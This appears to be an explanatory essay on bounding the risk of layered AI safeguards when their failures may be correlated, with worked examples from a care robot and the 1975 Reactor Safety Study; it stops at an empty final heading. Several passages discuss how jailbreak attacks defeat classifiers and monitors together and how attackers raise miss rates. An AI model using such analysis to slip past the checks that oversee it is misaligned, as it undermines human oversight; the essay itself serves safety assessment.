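# Bounding the risk of layered AI safeguards when the dependence between them is unknown

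## What the failure rates of single safeguards say about the whole

Companies that deploy large AI models seldom trust a single measure to keep a model from doing harm. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers (models that only sort text into allowed and forbidden) on users' inputs and the main model's answers. Monitoring software flags suspicious patterns of use, and people review some of the doubtful cases. Each measure is a safeguard, or layer, and all the layers between one threat and the harm make up a stack. Safety engineers call the strategy of using several layers defence in depth, and other industries, including nuclear power, relied on it long before AI developers did. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its published approach to misuse and that OpenAI lists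 it among its core safety principles.

Much of the appeal of layered safeguards comes from multiplying their failure rates. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful cases when tested alone, the argument goes, all three together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one case in a thousand. Dung and Mai calculate that ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together with probability 0.0000000001 if their failures were independent, but with probability 0.1 if each failed exactly when the others did. The failure rate of each technique is the same in both calculations.

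People use this arithmetic to justify real systems. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) finds that it underlies the gates that check the actions of AI agents, which are models that can use tools and so can delete a database or leak a password. If a set of fixed rules misses 13.4% of the actions it should block, and an AI judge misses 10.5%, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of about 1.4% getting past both. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same calculation as a short program, and a comment in the multiplication loop includes the words "independence assumption".

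### The assumption inside the product

The miss rate of a layer is the probability that it fails to stop a case it should stop. A joint failure is the event that two or more layers fail on the same case. For two layers A and B, one formula always holds:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Testing layer B alone measures its miss rate over all harmful cases. This equals its miss rate on the cases that get past layer A only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure does not change the probability of another's. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful cases when tested alone, the first lets 100 of 1,000 through. For the product of the three rates to give the correct overall miss rate, the second must stop 90 of those 100, and the third must stop 9 of the remaining 10.

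But those 100 cases got through because they were hard for the first layer, and whatever made them hard may also make them hard for the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two examples. An input that fools one provider's model also fools a judge model from the same provider, and a transliteration from Telugu that the input classifier cannot parse also gets past the output classifier. If all 100 cases are hard in this way for every layer, all 100 reach the user, and the three layers together stop no more than the first would alone.

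Reliability engineers use fault trees for this sort of reasoning. A fault tree is a diagram that puts the harmful event at the top and derives it from simpler failures, joined by gates. Under an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives the example of an explosion that needs both a fuel spill and a spark. Under an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough.

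A safeguard stack contains both AND and OR gates. Harm gets through only if every layer misses it, which is an AND gate, or redundant structure. Yang notes that a false alarm occurs if any one layer flags a harmless action, which is an OR gate, or series structure. For independent events with probabilities a and b, the AND gate gives ab and the OR gate gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Ferson and colleagues warn against using these formulas automatically. A single fire, flood or manufacturing fault can disable several components at once, and engineers call such an event a common cause. Citing a standard handbook on fault trees, Ferson and colleagues add that common-cause failures can often dominate random hardware failures in practice.

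### What the miss rates alone can establish

Suppose layer A misses 10% of harmful cases and layer B misses 20%, but nobody knows how often they miss the same case. Of 1,000 harmful cases run through both layers, let x be the number that both miss. The two miss rates determine the row and column totals of a two-by-two table, and x then determines its four cells.

| | B misses | B stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
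| A misses | x | 100 − x | 100 |
| A stops | 200 − x | 700 + x | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

No cell can hold a negative number of cases, so the top row requires x to be between 0 and 100. The bottom-left cell requires x to be at most 200 and the bottom-right cell requires it to be at least −700, but the top row's limits are already tighter. So between 0% and 10% of the cases get past both layers. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a textbook, derives the limits from the four cells in the same way and notes that people occasionally forget the condition from the last one. That condition matters when the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. If A missed 60% and B missed 70%, for example, at least 30% of cases would get past both.

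In general, for miss rates a and b:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b).

The OR gate follows from the same table. To count the cases that at least one layer misses, add the two totals and subtract the cases counted twice, which gives 300 − x. As x runs from 0 to 100, this falls from 300 to 200. In general:

max(a, b) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, a + b).

These are the Fréchet bounds, the lowest and highest values a combined probability can take when only the marginals are known, which here are the miss rates of the individual layers. If the layers were independent, x would be 20, so the interval includes the multiplied figure of 2%, but it also includes 10%, which is five times as large.

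No formula can narrow the interval without more information, because the layers could really behave as either end describes. At the upper end, all 100 of A's misses are among B's 200, so B stops nothing that A lets through and the stack is exactly as good as A alone. Ferson and colleagues suggest that components from a single vendor, or with the same inspection and repair history, may be closer to this pattern than to independence. At the lower end, the misses do not overlap, so B stops everything that A lets through. Their example of a tendency in that direction is a pair of redundant safety systems in which one always starts first for a particular kind of trigger, so it wears while the other stays fresh.

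Both patterns fit the tested rates of 10% and 20%, and so does every value of x in between. Statisticians call such a bound sharp, because any narrower interval would be false for some pair of layers with the same tested rates. Overlap affects the two gates in opposite ways, since full overlap maximises the chance that both layers fail but minimises the chance that at least one does. With two layers, the intervals for the two gates are equally wide, because each extra case that both layers miss reduces by one the number of cases that at least one layer misses. With three or more layers, the widths can differ.

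For n layers with miss rates a₁ to aₙ, the bounds become:

max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(a₁, …, aₙ)

max(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, a₁ + … + aₙ).

The layers cannot all fail together more often than the best layer fails, since every case they all miss is one that the best layer misses. The lower limit comes from counting successes. Layer i stops a share 1 − aᵢ of the cases, so together the layers stop at most the sum of these shares, and at least the remainder gets past all of them. The three layers from the start, at 10% each, therefore all miss together between 0% and 10% of the time. That range includes the advertised 0.1%, but also 10%, which is a hundred times higher. With the ten techniques of Dung and Mai, the upper limit is a billion times the product of the individual failure rates.

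The interval is this wide because the layers' individual miss rates only weakly constrain how the layers fail together. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) describes this joint behaviour as the probabilities of the 2ⁿ cells of a Venn diagram for n layers. With three layers, there are eight cell probabilities but only four equations, one for each miss rate and one requiring the probabilities to sum to one, which leaves four degrees of freedom. With ten layers, there are 1,024 cell probabilities and eleven equations.

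George Boole studied limits of this kind in his *Laws of Thought* (1854), and Ferson and colleagues, following an earlier thesis, trace the bounds on joint failure to page 299 of that book. Kaski and colleagues credit Boole with the bounds on the probability that at least one event occurs, and Maurice Fréchet with the proof that these bounds cannot be tightened without information about dependence. Fréchet's paper, *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935), also showed that the bounds hold under every form of dependence. Kaski and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of some joint events are known as well, finding the best interval for the probability of at least one event is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

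Suppose that an assessor does not know how strongly the failures of two layers depend on each other but is confident that the dependence is zero or positive, so that one layer's failure does not make the other's less likely. For this case, Ferson and colleagues give a narrower interval, with joint failure between ab and min(a, b). For the layers at 10% and 20%, that is between 2% and 10%. The product, 2%, was inside the wider interval but is the lower end of this one, so an assessor who multiplies the rates is reporting the best case. The assumption still needs an argument, because layers built on different principles can fail together slightly less often than independent layers would, and Yang's data contain some such pairs.

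### Correlation and its ceiling

When test data on both layers exist, researchers usually sum up the dependence in one number, the phi correlation. Score each case 1 if the layer misses it and 0 if it does not, do the same for the other layer, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two columns. The average of the first column is a and its variance is a(1 − a), with b and b(1 − b) for the second. The average of the product of the columns is the share of cases that both layers miss. Put these into the definition of correlation, rearrange, and the result is an identity:

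P(both fail) = ab + phi × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives a formula for how often two defences both fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model past its own refusals. If the defences have miss rates p₁ and p₂, their joint failure rate is p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where phi is the correlation between their failures. Multiplying the miss rates assumes that phi is 0 and so leaves out the second term, which may not be small. For miss rates of 10% and 20%, the joint failure rate is 0.02 + 0.12 × phi, so a phi of only 0.1 raises it from 2% to 3.2%.

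For a given positive correlation, multiplying the layers' failure rates underestimates their joint failure rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. If two layers each miss 1%, the product is 0.01%, but the same phi of 0.1 raises their joint failure rate to about 0.11%, eleven times the product. An assessor could easily dismiss a correlation of 0.1 as negligible and underestimate the joint failure rate by that factor.

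Large values of phi mislead in the other direction. A phi of 1 would mean that the two columns agree on every case. If B misses 200 cases and A misses 100, they must disagree on at least 100 of them, so phi cannot get there. The highest attainable value occurs when A's misses all lie inside B's, and for a ≤ b Yang gives it as

maximum phi = √( a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)) ).

If two layers have failure rates of 10% and 20%, the phi coefficient between their failures can be at most 0.67. At that value the second layer adds nothing, because it fails whenever the first does, although a phi of 0.67 might look like only a moderately strong correlation.

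Ferson and colleagues illustrate the limits on correlation with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. If one column has 290 ones and 710 zeros and another has 220 ones and 780 zeros, sorting both the same way gives a correlation of 0.831, and sorting one in reverse gives −0.339. Every other ordering gives a correlation within that range. Putting −1 into the identity, which is below the minimum, gives an impossible joint probability of −0.124. Because of these limits, Yang reports phi next to its ratio to the maximum, and Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that phi values from pairs with different miss rates are not comparable until they are normalised.

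For two layers, phi and the miss rates determine the whole table. With three layers, the three miss rates and three pairwise correlations still leave one of the eight cells free.

### More tests of each layer do not help with this

The miss rates are themselves estimates, and their sampling error is separate from ignorance about dependence. If a layer misses 10 of 100 test cases, its estimated miss rate of 10% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so at the same miss rate it would be 0.3 points with 10,000 cases.

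Layers that never fail in testing follow a similar rule. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing whole AI systems, lists how many trials without a single failure are needed to bound a miss rate with 95% confidence: 29 for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The rule assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate, and a determined attacker does not draw attacks at random. (Where a miss rate is known only as a range, engineers can carry the range through a fault tree, if need be as a probability box, a pair of curves between which an unknown distribution must lie.)

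Testing each layer alone does not show how the layers' failures depend on each other. Even if unlimited trials established that A misses exactly 10% and B exactly 20%, both could still fail together anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. *R-BED* therefore tells assessors to use the Fréchet interval for two controls unless someone has demonstrated independence.

Multiplying the miss rates of separate layers is tempting because it greatly reduces the testing needed to claim a low joint rate. Suppose that two layers have each passed 299 tests without a miss, so that each plausibly misses less than 1% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is below 0.01%, or one case in ten thousand. Establishing that figure directly would require running about 30,000 harmful cases through both layers together without a miss. The independence assumption therefore replaces some 29,000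 test runs that nobody has done. Without it, the same evidence supports a bound of only 1% on joint failure, the same as for a single layer.

Guessing the form of the dependence and fitting it to data does not help much either. A common choice is a copula, a function that joins marginals into one joint distribution. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an example with three components that each succeed 60% of the time. Under a standard Gaussian copula, all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. Under another joint distribution with the same success rates for every component and every pair, all three succeed only 33.0% of the time. Data on single components and pairs cannot distinguish the two. If the second distribution is the true one and an analyst fits the copula, the confidence interval narrows around 39.2% as data accumulate. The paper proves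 that the lower confidence limit then almost surely ends up above the true rate, so a larger sample makes the guarantee worse.

Only tests that give both layers the same cases can supply the missing number, x. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that researchers often attack each defence separately and tune the attack each time, so the prompt that beats one layer differs from the prompt that beats the other. Two lists of successful attacks on the same harmful topics therefore do not show how often the same prompt beats both layers. The order of the layers also matters, because a layer that rewrites a prompt changes what the next one judges.

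## A care robot with three safety layers: any failure versus all failures

When one failed layer is enough to cause harm, the layers' miss rates can bound a system's risk to within a factor of two, but when every layer has to fail, the same rates can leave the risk almost unknown. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that allows both calculations. A caregiver in a home for elderly people tells a service robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have drunk enough, bring water if they need it, and disturb nobody during rest periods. A large language model turns the instruction into a plan, which must then pass three safety layers.

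The user-intent layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It compares the plan with the instruction, the facility's rules and some ethical limits, and verifies that the person who gave the instruction was authorized to give it. It rejects a plan that omits the water, sends the robot into a room during rest hours without permission, or takes it through a bathroom with its cameras on.

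The operating-conditions layer checks the robot's sensor data against the conditions in which the robot is certified to work. In the example, it blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still within the certified range, as long as the robot stays below a speed limit.

The motion-control layer works while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the arm's force as it hands over a glass. When rearranged furniture blocks the delivery point in Room 18, it reports the obstacle to the operating-conditions layer so that the robot can change its plan.

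### Why all three must hold

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can do all of this, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Two runs of the robot can have the same plan and differ only in whether Room 15 is in use, so checking the plan alone cannot distinguish them. Two runs can also have the same plan and building and differ only in whether the robot bumps into someone on the way. Delaying the plan check until the robot is moving does not help, because by then the robot may have done something irreversible.

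They conclude from this that any design with fewer than three stages either leaves one kind of safety unchecked or contains the three stages under another name. The second half makes this claim hard to refute, because a single component that ran all three checks at the right times would count as three layers. The arithmetic needs only the weaker claim that one layer's success does not make up for another's failure. A well-chosen plan does not prevent a collision, and careful driving does not make it right to enter Room 15. They therefore call the robot safe only if all three layers do what they guarantee. Any one failure makes it unsafe, so an OR gate joins the three failures, and the layers form a series structure.

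This definition is somewhat stricter than a count of actual harms. If the user-intent layer wrongly allowed a robot into a bathroom, the operating-conditions layer might stop it, because that layer also covers privacy restrictions. The mistake would still count as a failure.

### At least one layer fails

In their worked example, Bensalem and colleagues use success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, which they describe as illustrative. The first is based on published tests in which a rule-enforcement tool prevented every hazardous action by physical agents and over 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents. The second assumes a purpose-built checker, since language models without one missed 12.24% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 70.72% when testers disguised them. The third is closer to a judgement, based on hardware experiments in which similar controllers reduced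 safety violations.

The miss rates are therefore 5%, 10% and 8%. The probability that at least one layer fails is at least 10%, because the operating-conditions layer alone fails that often. It is exactly 10% if the other two layers fail only in those runs. It reaches its maximum of 23%, the sum of the three rates, if no two layers ever fail in the same run. If the layers fail independently, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or 21.3%.

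The figure under independence is near the top of the interval because independent failures at these rates seldom coincide, so their overlap reduces the sum of the layers' failure rates by only 1.7 points. The figure would be lower if the layers tended to fail together. Bensalem and colleagues expect this to some extent, since several layers may use the same language model, and they conclude that assuming independence would then make their estimate too pessimistic.

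They also consider a favourable case in which the user-intent layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later. The operating-conditions layer then succeeds on 94% of the plans the first layer handled correctly, and the motion-control layer succeeds 96% of the time when both earlier layers have succeeded. The robot is safe in 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% under independence.

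If all these figures describe the same runs, the improvement implies that the two layers tend to fail together. The operating-conditions layer fails in 10% of all runs but in only 6% of those where the user-intent layer succeeds, so it must fail in 86% of the remaining 5% of runs, where the user-intent layer fails. Both layers would then fail in 4.3% of runs, compared with 0.5% if their failures were independent. This overlap helps a robot that needs both layers to work, but it would be a serious defect in a pair of layers meant to back each other up.

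*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves the general version for positively associated failures and illustrates it with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. Positive dependence lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.75% to 8.33% and raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%. Both chances change by 1.42 percentage points, which cuts the first by about a seventh and makes the second almost seven times as large.

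Li also measured how much studying the dependence helps an assessor in a series system. A language model first classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack, and an error at either stage counted as a failure. The correlation between the two stages' errors averaged 0.30. Auditing both stages together gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the sum of the separate limits when the audit was large enough, but a looser one when it covered too few cases. A method that used only the separate certificates and a bound on their overlap tightened the limit by 0.6% on average. Adding the miss rates for an OR gate therefore loosens the limit only a little.

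### The same rates in redundant layers

Now suppose the rates of 5%, 10% and 8% belong to three layers that guard against the same harm, such as three filters that each look for requests to build a weapon. Dung and Mai call safety techniques redundant when each is meant to be sufficient alone. A small part of the robot's design is redundant in this way. Each layer can set a speed limit and the robot obeys the lowest, so a limit that is too high does no damage if another is low enough.

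Harm now requires all three layers to fail. They cannot all fail more often than the most reliable one does, so the probability of harm is at most 5%, and the lower limit is zero. If the layers fail independently, the probability is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.04%, which is 125 times smaller than the upper limit.

The lower limit is zero because the layers' success rates add up to 277%, and a total of 100% or more makes it possible for every case to be caught by at least one layer. With three layers, the limit rises above zero only if the average miss rate exceeds two thirds. Few developers would knowingly deploy layers that miss so often, but an attacker can push miss rates that high. If three layers each missed 70.72% of disguised requests, the rate mentioned above, at least 12% would get through all three.

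The series interval cannot become so wide in relative terms. Its lower limit is the largest miss rate and its upper limit is at most the sum of all three, so the upper limit is never more than three times the lower. Here the ratio is 2.3.

A rare common cause of failure affects the two structures very differently. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider's underground experiments, notes that two supposedly separate barriers may share, for example, a sensor, a power supply, a software process or a maintenance procedure.

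Suppose one fault disables all three layers in 0.5% of cases, and the layers otherwise fail independently, with their total failure rates still 5%, 10% and 8%. The chance that all three fail is then 0.53%, about thirteen times the 0.04% expected under full independence. The chance that at least one fails drops from 21.3% to 20.5%.

The overlap can be much larger with AI components. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and varied whether the two agents used the same model. When the agents shared a model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which at least one failed. In 100 such missions, each agent therefore failed on 95 on average. If the agents had been checking each other, each would have caught about 5 of the other's 95 failures.

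Evidence is mixed on whether a second model would fix this. In those missions, replacing one agent's model significantly weakened the association, but also switching to a different vendor made no significant further difference. Li, however, compared same-model and cross-model pairs and attributed the remaining dependence to inputs that were difficult for any model.

### Between one failure and all of them

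A majority vote among three reviewers falls between the two structures, because a harmful case gets through when at least two of them err. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, derives sharp limits on the probability that at least k of n events occur when only their separate probabilities are known. Applied to the robot's three miss rates, his formulas give the middle row below.

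| Harm occurs if | Lowest possible | Under independence | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one layer fails | 10% | 21.3% | 23% |
| at least two layers fail | 0% | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| all three layers fail | 0% | 0.04% | 5% |

The three failure rates add up to 23%, and each harmful case requires at least two failures, so at most 11.5% of cases can be harmful. The rate reaches 11.5% if the 5% and 10% layers fail together in 3.5% of cases, the 5% and 8% layers in 1.5%, and the 10% and 8% layers in 6.5%. A majority vote can therefore let through more harmful cases than its worst layer would alone, although only about 1.6% of cases would be harmful if the layers failed independently.

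### Adding layers

To see the effect of the number of layers by itself, let every layer fail 10% of the time.

| Layers | All fail: possible range | All fail: independent | At least one fails: possible range | At least one fails: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.00001 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.41 |

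For redundant layers, the range stays the same however many there are, while the estimate that assumes independence shrinks tenfold with each added layer. The upper limit is 10 times that estimate with two layers and 10,000 times with five. The drop in the estimate from 0.01 with two layers to 0.00001 with five comes entirely from assuming independence.

Each layer added in series widens the range by 0.10, because it may bring new failures or repeat old ones. The number of layers can depend on how someone defines safety. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) divides robot safety into action, decision and human-centred safety, and the last includes whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy over time. If the care home made predictability and trust a fourth requirement with a 5% failure rate, the upper limit for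 the robot would rise from 23% to 28% and the lower limit would stay at 10%.

If ten layers in series each fail 10% of the time, the upper limit on the system's failure rate reaches 1 and is no longer informative. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that m components have a guaranteed success rate of zero whenever their average reliability is below 1 − 1/m. Four components that each work less than 75% of the time meet this condition. A long chain of mediocre steps may still work much of the time, but the separate rates cannot guarantee it.

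Assuming independence does not greatly understate the risk of a series structure, where any single failure is enough to cause harm. Let s be the sum of the layers' miss rates. Because 1 − a ≤ e^(−a) for each miss rate a, the independent estimate of the chance of at least one failure is at least 1 − e^(−s). This is at least 63% of the upper limit, min(1, s), so the true probability can exceed the independent estimate by a factor of at most about 1.6, for any number of layers. No such limit on the factor exists for redundant layers, where harm requires every layer to fail.

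### Where the assumption does its damage

Most harm trees contain both AND and OR gates. Suppose the robot's operators replace its operating-conditions layer with two redundant checkers that each miss 10% of the time, and keep the other two layers. The tree now has an AND gate for the two checkers below the OR gate for the whole robot. If all failures are independent, the two checkers miss together 1% of the time, and the robot is unsafe in 13.5% of runs.

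If an assessor drops the independence assumption only at the OR gate, the highest possible figure for the robot rises to 14%. If the assessor drops it only between the two checkers, their joint miss rate could be as high as 10%, and the robot's highest possible figure becomes 21.3%, the same as without the second checker. The assumption matters most at the AND gates, where it lets a backup lower the estimate, so evidence about how layers fail together is worth collecting there first.

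The contrast grows as failures become rarer. Ferson and colleagues consider two events with probabilities of at most 0.0025 and 0.00035. The probability that at least one occurs is at most 0.00285 with no assumption about dependence, and assuming independence changes this limit only in the fourth significant figure. The probability that both occur is at most 0.00035 with no assumption, but at most 0.000000875 under independence, which is 400 times smaller.

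An extra layer lowers the upper limit for an AND gate only if it has a lower miss rate than the best existing layer. Suppose the three redundant layers, with miss rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, gain a fourth that misses 6%. The estimate that assumes independence falls from 0.04% to 0.0024%, but the upper limit stays at 5%. If the fourth layer missed 3% instead, the limit would fall to 3%. An assessor who relied only on the limit would give a developer no credit for a decent backup that was no better than the best existing layer, even if in practice it caught most of what the others missed.

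## The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975: a value between two bounds

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, estimated how often accidents would melt a reactor's core and how much harm they would do. The team could not measure how often backups fail together, so it chose a number between the product of their separate failure probabilities, which assumes independence, and the worst case. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work. He proposed combining fault trees with the growing body of operating data, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

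No commercial reactor had yet suffered a core melt, so the team had to build its estimate from the failure rates of parts. It had figures for single pumps and valves, but much less evidence on how often a part and its backup failed together.

*Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) explains the team's method with two valves that an operator might leave closed after maintenance. The lower limit on the probability that both are left closed is the product of the two error probabilities, as if the errors were independent. The upper limit is the smaller of the two probabilities. For what the team called loose coupling, the estimate is the geometric mean of the limits, which is the square root of their product. If each error has a probability of 0.01, the limits are 0.0001 and 0.01, and the estimate is √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001.

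The team assumed that the possible values between the limits followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median is the geometric mean of the limits. In the NRC's *Failure Data* (1975), an appendix to the study, the team explained that the results of a risk assessment need to be accurate only to about a factor of ten. The estimate of 0.001 for the two valves just meets this standard, because the limits of 0.0001 and 0.01 each differ from it by a factor of ten. For two valves that each fail with probability 0.0001, however, the estimate could be off by a factor of 100.

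### The Lewis review

After a long controversy over the study, the NRC appointed a group under Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed fault trees but rejected the square-root method, writing that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

Their example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, all fail. The calculation implies that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion demands. For the upper limit, the team assumed that when one rod fails, there is a 1% chance that all three do, which gives one in a million. The geometric mean of the two limits is one in a billion.

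The result depends heavily on choices that the team could not defend. The team set its upper limit below the worst case, in which all three rods fail together as often as one rod fails, or once in 10,000. With the worst case as the upper limit, the same method gives one in 100 million, ten times the published figure. Lewis and colleagues also tried a normal distribution instead of the lognormal, which makes the estimate the ordinary average of the team's two limits. This gives about one in two million, or 500 times the published figure. They found no reason to prefer the lognormal distribution or to think that the two limits lay symmetrically around the truth, and they called the lower limit absurdly low.

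They thought operating experience offered a better estimate. Engineers testing a US-designed reactor in Germany had found its shutdown system inoperable. One such failure in 659 reactor-years gives a rate of 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system was down when needed was about 0.00006, four to five times the study's estimate. But with only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it, so the German failure does not refute the study's figure.

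Where data were insufficient, Lewis and colleagues preferred to give bounds instead of a single number and carry the uncertainty through the rest of the calculation. The study team had not done this for the control rods, and the review group concluded that the study's overall margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. The group added that bounds are useful only if they are not too wide. That advice is hard to follow when the dependence is unknown, because for the three rods the upper bound (the single-rod rate) is 100 million times the lower bound (the independent product).

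### Why should the geometric mean be right?

The geometric mean has the smallest worst-case error of any estimate, if error is measured as the ratio between the estimate and the truth. But this measure treats an estimate ten times too low as no worse than one ten times too high, and in safety work the low one is usually more dangerous.

The lognormal assumption does not settle which value to use either. Samanta and Mitra assume that the limits for the two valves are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the distribution. The median is then 0.001, but the mean, which determines the expected number of accidents, is about 0.0027. With a normal distribution and the same limits, both are about 0.005. Samanta and Mitra concede that without data no other distribution is easier to justify, so they try several and treat the spread of the results as part of the uncertainty.

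The method is easier to test by what it assumes about the second component once the first has failed. For two components that each fail with probability p, the limits are p² and p, so the estimate is p × √p. This assumes that the second component fails in a fraction √p of the cases in which the first does. That fraction is 10% at p = 0.01, 1% at p = 0.0001 and 0.1% at p = 0.000001.

So the method implies weaker dependence between components when they are more reliable. Fires, floods and shared power supplies give no reason to expect this. Better components have fewer failures of their own, so shared causes can account for a larger fraction of the remaining failures. Consistent with this, Samanta and Mitra find that the method increasingly underestimates joint failure as the individual failure probability falls.

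### Why should the independent product be the floor?

The Fréchet lower bound for the two valves is zero, not the product, so using it would make the geometric mean zero as well. The method can give a usable answer only if the analyst has already ruled out negative dependence.

For identical components in the same conditions, that assumption is reasonable. Suppose two valves each fail 0.2% of the time in good conditions and 1.8% in bad ones, and the two conditions are equally common. Each valve then fails 1% of the time overall, and the product of the two rates is 0.01%. Even if the valves fail independently within each condition, both fail 0.0164% of the time. Variation in shared conditions always raises the joint failure rate of identical components above the product in this way.

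Different components can behave in the opposite way. If the conditions that are bad for one valve are good for the other, both fail together only 0.0036% of the time, about a third of the product of their failure probabilities. Assuming independence then overstates the risk, so the product is not a valid lower bound.

An accident shows how far the probability of joint failure can exceed the product of the individual failure probabilities. In March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the study, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. Lewis and colleagues report that builders had violated the rules for keeping the cables of redundant systems apart. Seven of the eleven pressure relief valves failed early in the fire. The other four failed together after five and a half hours because they all relied on one tank of compressed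 air, which ran out.

### The beta factor

Engineers replaced the square root with a fraction they could estimate from operating records. K. N. Fleming developed the beta-factor model at Gulf General Atomics for a risk assessment of gas-cooled reactors. It divides a component's failures into independent failures and failures with a common cause, and β is the fraction with a common cause. If 10 of every 100 recorded pump failures had a common cause, β would be 0.1.

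In its simplest form, the model assumes that a common cause disables every redundant component at once. Two components that each fail with a small probability p then fail together with probability

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure and the second is the chance that both components fail independently. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, their sum is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Samanta and Mitra report that Fleming and a colleague estimated β for six types of component and found values mostly between 0.1 and 0.2.

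At p = 0.01, the square-root method gives almost the same answer, because √0.01 happens to equal a β of 0.1. At p = 0.0001, it gives one in a million, while a β between 0.1 and 0.2 gives 10 to 20 in a million. The methods also give different estimates of how much extra components help. The table shows the estimated chance that all components fail if each fails with probability 0.01.

| Components | Independent product | Square-root method | Beta factor, β = 0.1 | Worst case |
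|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The square-root method lowers the estimate tenfold for each extra component, even without new evidence about dependence. Under the beta-factor method, a third component removes little more than the small independent term from the estimate, and a fourth barely lowers it further.

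The beta factor drew criticism too. Samanta and Mitra note that people who estimate β for a set of three components may give an event that disables two the same weight as one that disables all three. Other critics doubted that the ratio of common-cause to total failures meant much, since nobody had shown that the two kinds of failure were similar. Samanta and Mitra add that one operator's successive mistakes follow a different pattern from hardware faults and so need their own model.

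An analyst who keeps β fixed when p falls can also underestimate the joint failure probability. Suppose a manufacturer halves the independent failures of the components above but leaves the common causes unchanged. The failure rate drops from 0.01 to 0.0055, and an analyst who still uses β = 0.1 would estimate a joint failure probability of about 0.0006. But the common causes still disable both components 0.1% of the time, so the joint probability is still about 0.001. β has risen to 0.18 because common causes now make up 18% of each component's failures.

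Later models distinguish more kinds of event. William Vesely adapted a statistical model by Marshall and Olkin that gives a separate failure rate to each set of components that one cause can disable. Three components have seven such sets, so the model needs far more data than the beta factor. One simplified version separates how often a common cause occurs from how many components it is likely to disable.

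Regulators eventually turned this work into standard practice. Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1988) set out a framework for the NRC and the US power industry, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted it for its own procedures. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause* (O'Connor and Mosleh) describes one of the most widely used successors, the alpha-factor model. It estimates the ratio of independent to common-cause failures from data, and the NRC supports it with a database of common-cause events. When inspectors find a deficiency in one component that could have affected its redundant counterparts, NRC analysts adjust the common-cause probability for the whole group.

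### The same idea for AI detectors

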